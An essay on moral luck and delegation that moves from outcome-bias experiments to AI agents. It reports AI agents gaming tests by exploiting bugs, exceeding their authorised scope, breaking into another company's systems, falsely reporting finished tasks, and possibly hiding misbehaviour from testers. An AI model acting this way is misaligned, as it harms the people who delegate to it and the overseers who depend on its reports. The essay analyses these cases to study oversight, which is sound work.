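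Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, showed people the lucky and unlucky cases together, in conditions that encouraged reflection. The vast majority judged the lucky and the unlucky person equally blameworthy. If this is right, Nagel's puzzle is somewhat weaker, because it depends on a conflict between a principle we accept and judgments we cannot give up, and most people seem able to give up those judgments when they compare the cases.

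Baron and Hershey's first experiment is a partial exception, because each student rated both versions of a case and the bias still appeared. But the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Baron and Hershey kept the matching cases as far apart as possible in the questionnaire, so the students were not comparing them directly, and many of the students who did remember an earlier rating repeated it.

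Hindsight bias could explain why people who see only one case judge the unlucky person more harshly. Baron and Hershey cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's finding that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Somebody who hears only about Colin may think that any sensible landlord would have foreseen the death, and so rate him as more negligent than others rate Marta. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers in this area vary only intention and outcome, and leave out negligence. An apparent effect of luck may therefore partly reflect how careless people think someone was.

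Hindsight bias cannot explain everything, because people in the Dutch and American games knew the exact odds and still paid according to the result. People may also blame somebody for trusting the wrong person even when no harm follows. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes an experiment by the psychologist Liane Young about a father, Mitch, who reasonably believes that his son will stay out of the bath. Participants blamed Mitch more if the boy got in than if he stayed out, even when the boy was safe and enjoying himself. They might likewise blame Sunita for trusting a fitter who forgot to tighten the flue, even if an inspector found the fault before anybody was harmed. Her evidence about the fitter was as good as it would have been if he had remembered.

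### When the instruction leaves the intention out

Judging a delegator by her intention instead of the result requires knowing what she intended. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines people who could keep their intentions vague. In one task, participants could earn more by reporting a higher die roll than the one they had seen. Some left the reporting to a machine, which they could influence, depending on the condition, by choosing its training data or by setting a general goal that prioritised profit or honesty.

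People sought more cheating when they could bring it about in these indirect ways, such as by favouring profit, without having to write an instruction like "report a six when you see a two". According to an earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, this was true whether they chose to delegate or had to.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write plain-language instructions for large language models and for people. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions, although participants did not always ask them for more cheating. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it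 thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Read literally, that instruction contains no request for dishonesty. If the machine cheats, the participant can claim that it misunderstood, and if it reports honestly, nobody will wonder what the hint was for. The result is weak evidence of whether the participant meant the instruction literally or as a hint, because the machine might have cheated for someone who didn't want it to, or reported honestly for someone who hoped it would cheat.

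The choice of instruction is better evidence. Leaving the details to the delegate is often reasonable, but reporting a die roll needs no discretion, and "report the number you see" is shorter than the participant's hint. Wanting the machine to cheat is an obvious explanation for avoiding such an easy, clear and honest instruction. The inference is not certain, because someone who never thought about cheating would have avoided it for a different reason. The case is stronger against participants who were given profit and honesty as alternatives and chose profit.

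An observer who cannot tell what the participant intended can still criticise the instruction. Proper delegation requires clear instructions, and a delegator who leaves room for cheating when she could easily have ruled it out is careless at best. This criticism applies before the machine reports anything, and it still applies if the machine reports honestly.

The hint also shows that an intentional evaluation is not the same as a moral one. Suppose the participant wanted the machine to cheat and knew that it reliably would. She then gets the result she aimed at, in the way she intended, and little of this is due to luck. Her delegation succeeded in one sense, but she was not entitled to hand over the task, because she had no right to cheat and so no right to authorise anyone else to.

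### From how people judge to how they should

The experiments are good evidence that many people let results affect their judgment of a decision even when they know what the decision maker knew. This gives us reason to trust our first reaction to Sunita less. If her delegation strikes us as a failure, that may be because we know her tenant died.

But researchers asked participants about the quality of a decision, about competence and blame, or about money, not about whether a delegation had succeeded. Somebody who says that Sunita's delegation failed may only mean that she ended up without a safe boiler, which is true and involves no bias. The experiments give us reason to suspect him of bias only if he also concludes that she should have chosen somebody else.

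A survey also couldn't settle who deserves blame. If everyone blamed Colin more than Marta, they might all be wrong, and if everyone blamed them equally, Nagel could still ask whether the principle behind that verdict leaves anybody to blame at all. But evidence about *why* people judge as they do can weaken a judgment, so Nautilus slightly overstates the point when it says that whether we should hold people responsible for luck is "beyond the reach of science". If somebody blames Colin more only because she overestimates how likely the death was, she has a reason to reconsider once she learns this. It is a reason because she already accepts that blame should depend on the real odds, a standard she didn't get from an experiment.

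Most of the students whom Baron and Hershey asked seem to have accepted this standard too. People who hold it can put the findings to use by assessing a delegation before they know how it ended, as half of the Dutch investors had to. If they already know the outcome, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing the decision from the point of view of the person who made it. They can also imagine the same choice with a different ending, which is roughly what Kneer and Machery had their participants do.

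Outside the laboratory, people seldom get to make that comparison. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually hold inquiries into decisions that turn out well. After the death, an investigator will ask Colin how he found his fitter, but nobody will ask Marta how she found hers. She may well choose her next gas fitter from a card too.

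## AI agents that pass the test by the wrong means

Few people would investigate a success like Marta's, but people who test AI systems do investigate successes, and they sometimes find that a system passed by breaking the rules. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its test tasks. METR estimated the model's ability at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

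The hours refer to a measure called the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and worked out the length of task it could complete half the time. The length is the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that it is not how long the model can keep running.

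A small example with invented figures shows why the scoring matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Time a person needs | Passes within the rules | Passes by cheating | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 60, 40 and 20 per cent, so the horizon lies between 4 and 8 hours. If the testers discard the runs with cheating, the rates are 60, 57 and 40 per cent, and the horizon lies between 8 and 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 60, 70 and 70 per cent. These never fall to 50 per cent, so any estimate of the horizon has to extrapolate beyond the longest task in the test.

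METR normally counts cheating as failure, and on that basis GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the model's other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

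The figures are hard to interpret because when a model cheats on a run, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the way a task is delegated may be part of the cause.

### The test, the result and the instructions

Suppose Judith, who keeps a weather station's records, asks an AI agent for a program that converts old temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. She tells it to write the program itself and not to copy a commercial one, for which the station has no licence. She has also prepared some tests.

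| What the agent does | Does it pass the tests? | Is the program right? | Did the agent work as instructed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes a correct program. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It writes a program that goes wrong below zero, which no test covers. | Yes | No | Yes |
| It copies a correct commercial program. | Yes | Yes | No |
| It exploits a fault in the testing software and writes no working program. | Yes | No | No |
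| It writes a correct program, but Judith has put a wrong answer in one of the tests. | No | Yes | Yes |

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This definition covers both the copied program and the exploited fault, although only one of them gives Judith a working program.

Someone who judges delegations by their results has no reason to defend a pass that the agent got by exploiting a fault. Judith wanted converted temperatures, and a passed test is only evidence that she will get them, much as Leeson's reports were only evidence of profits. The copied program is a better test of judging by results, because it does everything Judith wanted a program to do. Someone who holds that view can reply, as with Leeson's forbidden trades, that Judith also wanted the agent to respect her ban.

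An agent sometimes has to fail at its task to follow its instructions. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test in which it gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. If the task is impossible, the best an agent can do is stay within its limits and report that it has failed. A delegator who judged only by whether the task was finished would rate that no better than a careless failure.

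These are OpenAI's figures for its own models, and a rate of zero in a test does not guarantee zero afterwards. A model that broke the rules in 3 per cent of runs would still complete 100 independent runs without a violation about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

### Meaningful human control

Judith would like the agent's work to depend on what she needs, so that if she needed something else, it would do something else. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) made this one of two conditions for what they call meaningful human control over an automated system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain both:

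- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour varies systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. It tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

A lucky result fails the tracking condition. The intern who clicked on the first fare got Ruth the refundable ticket she needed, but he would have clicked on the same fare if she had needed a different kind. The agent that exploits the fault in Judith's testing software also fails the condition, because its behaviour depends on the fault and not on her reason for wanting the program. It could have passed the test in the same way if she had wanted kelvins instead of degrees Celsius.

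The condition can also be met when the result is wrong. "Systematically" can allow for exceptions, so a system can track somebody's reasons in general and still make a mistake on a particular occasion, like Peter with his tide tables. How many exceptions are allowed is an open question here, as it was for Helen's navigators.

Tracking can also fail when each result looks fine on its own. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that answers messages and arranges meetings for the leader of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary or a marginal topic. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about supervising them. The system responds to her *proximal* reasons, which concern one meeting at a time, but not to her *distal* reasons,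 such as her longer-term plans and the commitments that come with her job.

The week's pattern is also a result, as a defender of judging by results can point out. But someone would only think to count the students if they knew what the group leader cares about.

Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, objects to how people usually apply both conditions. A system can track the relevant reasons only if someone has established which reasons are relevant, and Kuilman thinks it very unlikely that a designer could foresee every value, fact and affected person. Ruth had the same difficulty when she didn't think to mention her credit card.

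Kuilman objects that tracing tends to rely on who caused something and what they knew. These conditions work poorly for "unknown unknowns", things people don't realise they are missing. They also leave it unclear whether a designer is responsible for what a user does when the technology encouraged the action but did not force it. Kuilman therefore argues that tracing needs normative conditions.

This second objection seems right. A list of everything Judith knew about her agent would not show what she *should* have known, just as Isaac Gaunt's knowledge of brokers did not show what a prudent trustee would have noticed. The objection about relevance is harder to answer because it applies to any delegator who tries to give complete instructions.

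### Oversight before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues do not ask for complete instructions. They start from a practical problem with agents that handle dozens of items an hour. If the group leader approves every message, she might as well write them herself, but if she only looks at totals, she notices the neglected students too late. They propose that she do much of the overseeing in advance, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

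- the purposes of the delegation, and which of them come first when they conflict;
- the limits of the agent's authority;
- the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her.

Afterwards she reviews what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda. She may not have thought to mention supervision until she saw a week of refusals.

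This is a good answer to Kuilman when mistakes are easy to put right. The group leader can apologise to the students and see them next week. If the agent has sent a colleague's unpublished manuscript to a journalist, a better agenda next week won't undo the disclosure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* classifies tasks partly by whether someone can undo their effects, and recommends stricter limits on actions such as sending an outside email, deleting a database or making a trade. For such actions, the first version of the agenda has to be good, and Kuilman's objection still mostly holds.

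Baum and colleagues also consider a case where the agenda was reasonable, the group leader inspected the agent's work conscientiously, and harm occurred anyway. They think she is answerable but not to blame. The colleague whose manuscript leaked can demand an explanation, and the group leader owes one even if she did nothing wrong. She could not have foreseen this particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to guard against leaks in general, and she has to account for how she used it. If her account justifies or excuses what she did, nobody should blame her.

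This supports the second half of the thesis and explains why a bad result still seems to matter. The leak gives the colleague a reason to ask for an explanation, but whether the explanation is any good depends on what the group leader did beforehand.

Some luck remains, because two group leaders might write equally careful agendas and only one happen to include the consideration that turns out to matter. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach redistributes moral luck without removing it, and they distinguish a faulty agenda from an innocent failure to anticipate something.

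They also admit that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A manager can file a long agenda that no available mechanism makes the agent follow, and sign off logs that nobody has read. By their standard, this is not oversight. If a high-risk agent cannot yet meet their requirements, they would postpone using it rather than relax the requirements. They cite a study in which researchers tried to make working agents misbehave. Some agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed that they had not. A delegator who relies on such reports is in much the same position as the managers in London who relied on Leeson's figures.

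### What users count as a failure

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied complaints from people who delegate to AI agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They listed the kinds of failure described in 120 posts, used a language model to look for kinds they had missed, and ended up with 23. The model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 reports of failure in 4,367 posts. In a check against human judgments, about 95 per cent of its labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

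| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Achieved apparent success but missed the user's aim | 1.9% |

The bottom row is closest to what METR calls cheating. Its low share does not show that such failures are rare, because people post about what annoys them and can only post about what they notice. Mittal and colleagues used the forums to identify kinds of failure and did not try to estimate how common they are.

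They surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios about five of 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was, and how easy it would be to notice. Only 4 of the 17 people who read about apparent success had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds, participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing security controls was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice.

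If they are right, a user may be satisfied with an agent's results partly because she missed the worst failures. The evidence is indirect, because participants rated descriptions of failures, and in about half of the ratings they had never experienced the failure described. Those who had experienced a failure tended to consider it less serious and easier to notice.

Mittal and colleagues defined a delegation failure as a departure from the user's expectations of *how* an agent should carry out a task, and they left out cases in which an agent was unable to solve a problem. Citing their list as evidence that conduct matters as well as results would therefore be circular. A study they cite, by Pochampally and colleagues, is better evidence. It found that users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the final output as successful. Users might regret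 delegating because the agent wronged them, or because they expect an agent that has overstepped to cause damage later. Someone who judges by results could accept the second explanation.

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that performance is not enough to make a delegation legitimate. Users must also authorise it, set its limits, be able to reconstruct what the agent did and why, be able to interrupt or refuse it, and keep their own skills. The last condition concerns a harm that can't be seen in any single result. If Judith delegates all her programming for five years and every program is right, she may end up unable to tell when one is wrong.

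### Results that somebody has corrected

Judith could also misjudge her agent because somebody corrects its work before she sees it. Suppose the agent gets 80 per cent of its programs right, and a reviewer finds and repairs 90 per cent of the faulty ones. The share of correct programs that reach Judith is then

$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.98$$

Now suppose the agent gets worse and only 60 per cent of its programs are right. Judith receives

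$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.96$$

The agent makes twice as many errors as before, but she sees a fall of only two percentage points. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. The same formula gave the share of voyages on which Helen's ship reached port when she caught some of her navigator's mistakes.

In Azevedo's example, an agent has a demonstrated success rate of 0.667, and a corrector catches 70 per cent of its errors. This raises the success rate to 0.90, so the agent appears 35 per cent more competent than it is. The figure is this high partly because Azevedo's model gradually discounts old evidence, which puts the demonstrated rate below the agent's true skill of 0.80. Measured against true skill, the same corrector would make the agent look 17.5 per cent more competent (0.94 ÷ 0.80 = 1.175), which is still enough to mislead someone deciding whether to remove the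 corrector.

Masking can also hide how much correction a system needs. Azevedo considers an agent that is right 55 per cent of the time, a corrector who catches 65 per cent of the errors in the work he reviews, and a target of 80 per cent. The corrector has to review a share of the work equal to at least

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.55}{(1 - 0.55) \times 0.65} \approx 0.85$$

A manager who sees only that the system meets its target might conclude that the corrector could safely review half of the work.

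Azevedo recommends that delegators base an agent's authority on its uncorrected results. He supports this with a mathematical model, simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on those. Judith would still be judging the agent by results, so the arithmetic is no reason to judge it by its intentions instead. If she wants to know how well her whole arrangement works, including the reviewer, the corrected figure is the right one.

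### Results that are cheap to check

For some tasks, the result does seem to be enough. Suppose Emil, a mathematician, states a theorem in a formal language and asks an agent to prove it. A program can check every step of the proof. If the program accepts it, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the agent found the proof by insight or by trying symbols at random. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives mathematical proofs and formally verified software as examples of tasks that allow "trustless" delegation, in which the delegator does not need to trust the delegate. Open-ended research, by contrast, needs either a trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

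With a checker this good, Emil can even rely on a poor delegate. Suppose the agent finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 20. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

Each success is largely luck, but Emil can count on getting one. For tasks like his, luck in the delegate's performance does no harm, which limits the claim that luck is not enough.

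A defender of the thesis can accept this and still argue that the result is not luck from Emil's side. Proper delegation includes supervision that fits the stakes, and Emil supervises the agent by running the checker. His arrangement would work nearly every time, so he has control in the sense that mattered for Helen. The first half of the thesis therefore holds as a claim about the delegator's arrangements, but not as a claim that the delegate must be skilful.

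The argument depends on a check that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose Judith's agent also succeeds only once in 20 attempts, and her tests pass every right program but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that are right is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.51$$

Almost half of the programs that pass are wrong, even though the tests reject 95 per cent of wrong programs. That figure assumes that wrong programs pass by accident. If the agent looks for weaknesses in the tests, further attempts give it more chances to find one, and the share of passing programs that are correct may be much lower.

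Even a perfect proof checker doesn't check whether Emil stated the right theorem or how the agent found the proof. If he stated the wrong theorem, he gets a valid proof of something he didn't mean. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes this kind of mistake, in which the delegator specifies the goal badly, from an agent exploiting loopholes in the goal. And if the agent took over somebody else's computer to search for the proof, the proof would be just as valid.

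How far the exception extends depends on how much work resembles Emil's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of METR's measurements, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continuing exponential progress in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

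The gap exists partly because developers can train models by automatic trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. If so, good scores come mostly from the tasks best suited to judging by results, and they are a poor guide to whether that method would work on other tasks.

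### Can an agent without intentions follow an instruction?

Calderonio argued that the robots in his car factory only execute programs. If the same is true of AI agents, it may make no sense for Judith to ask whether her agent really followed her instruction.

Hamblin's definition of wholehearted satisfaction does not require the delegate to be conscious of following a plan. Tracking depends on what a system would do, and METR's definition of cheating mentions only behaviour.

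*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* goes further and treats agency in general as something people infer from how coherent a system's behaviour is over time. The evidence includes which goals the system prioritises, whether it adapts after failing, and whether it stays within its limits. Its "intent" is whatever it is committed to. By this standard, Judith could find out whether the agent is following her instruction by putting an obstacle in its way, changing what she asks for without changing the tests, or giving it a task it can complete only by breaking a rule. If it keeps pursuing what she asked for and stays within the limits she set, it is following her instruction in the sense that matters for relying on it.

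But she can observe only some of its behaviour. An agent that follows instructions only when it appears to be under test would look the same, in every test it recognised, as one that always follows them. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It added that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record, such as GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's test, is good evidence only to the extent that the testers can rule this out.

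The functional sense of following an instruction also leaves out the commitment to the delegator that Falcone and Castelfranchi's strict delegation includes. If Daniel copied a program after promising Ruth that he wouldn't, she could reproach him for breaking his word. It is doubtful whether an AI agent can make such a promise, however well it follows its instructions. If Judith's agent copies the commercial program, the licence holder will want a person to explain it, and that person may well be Judith.
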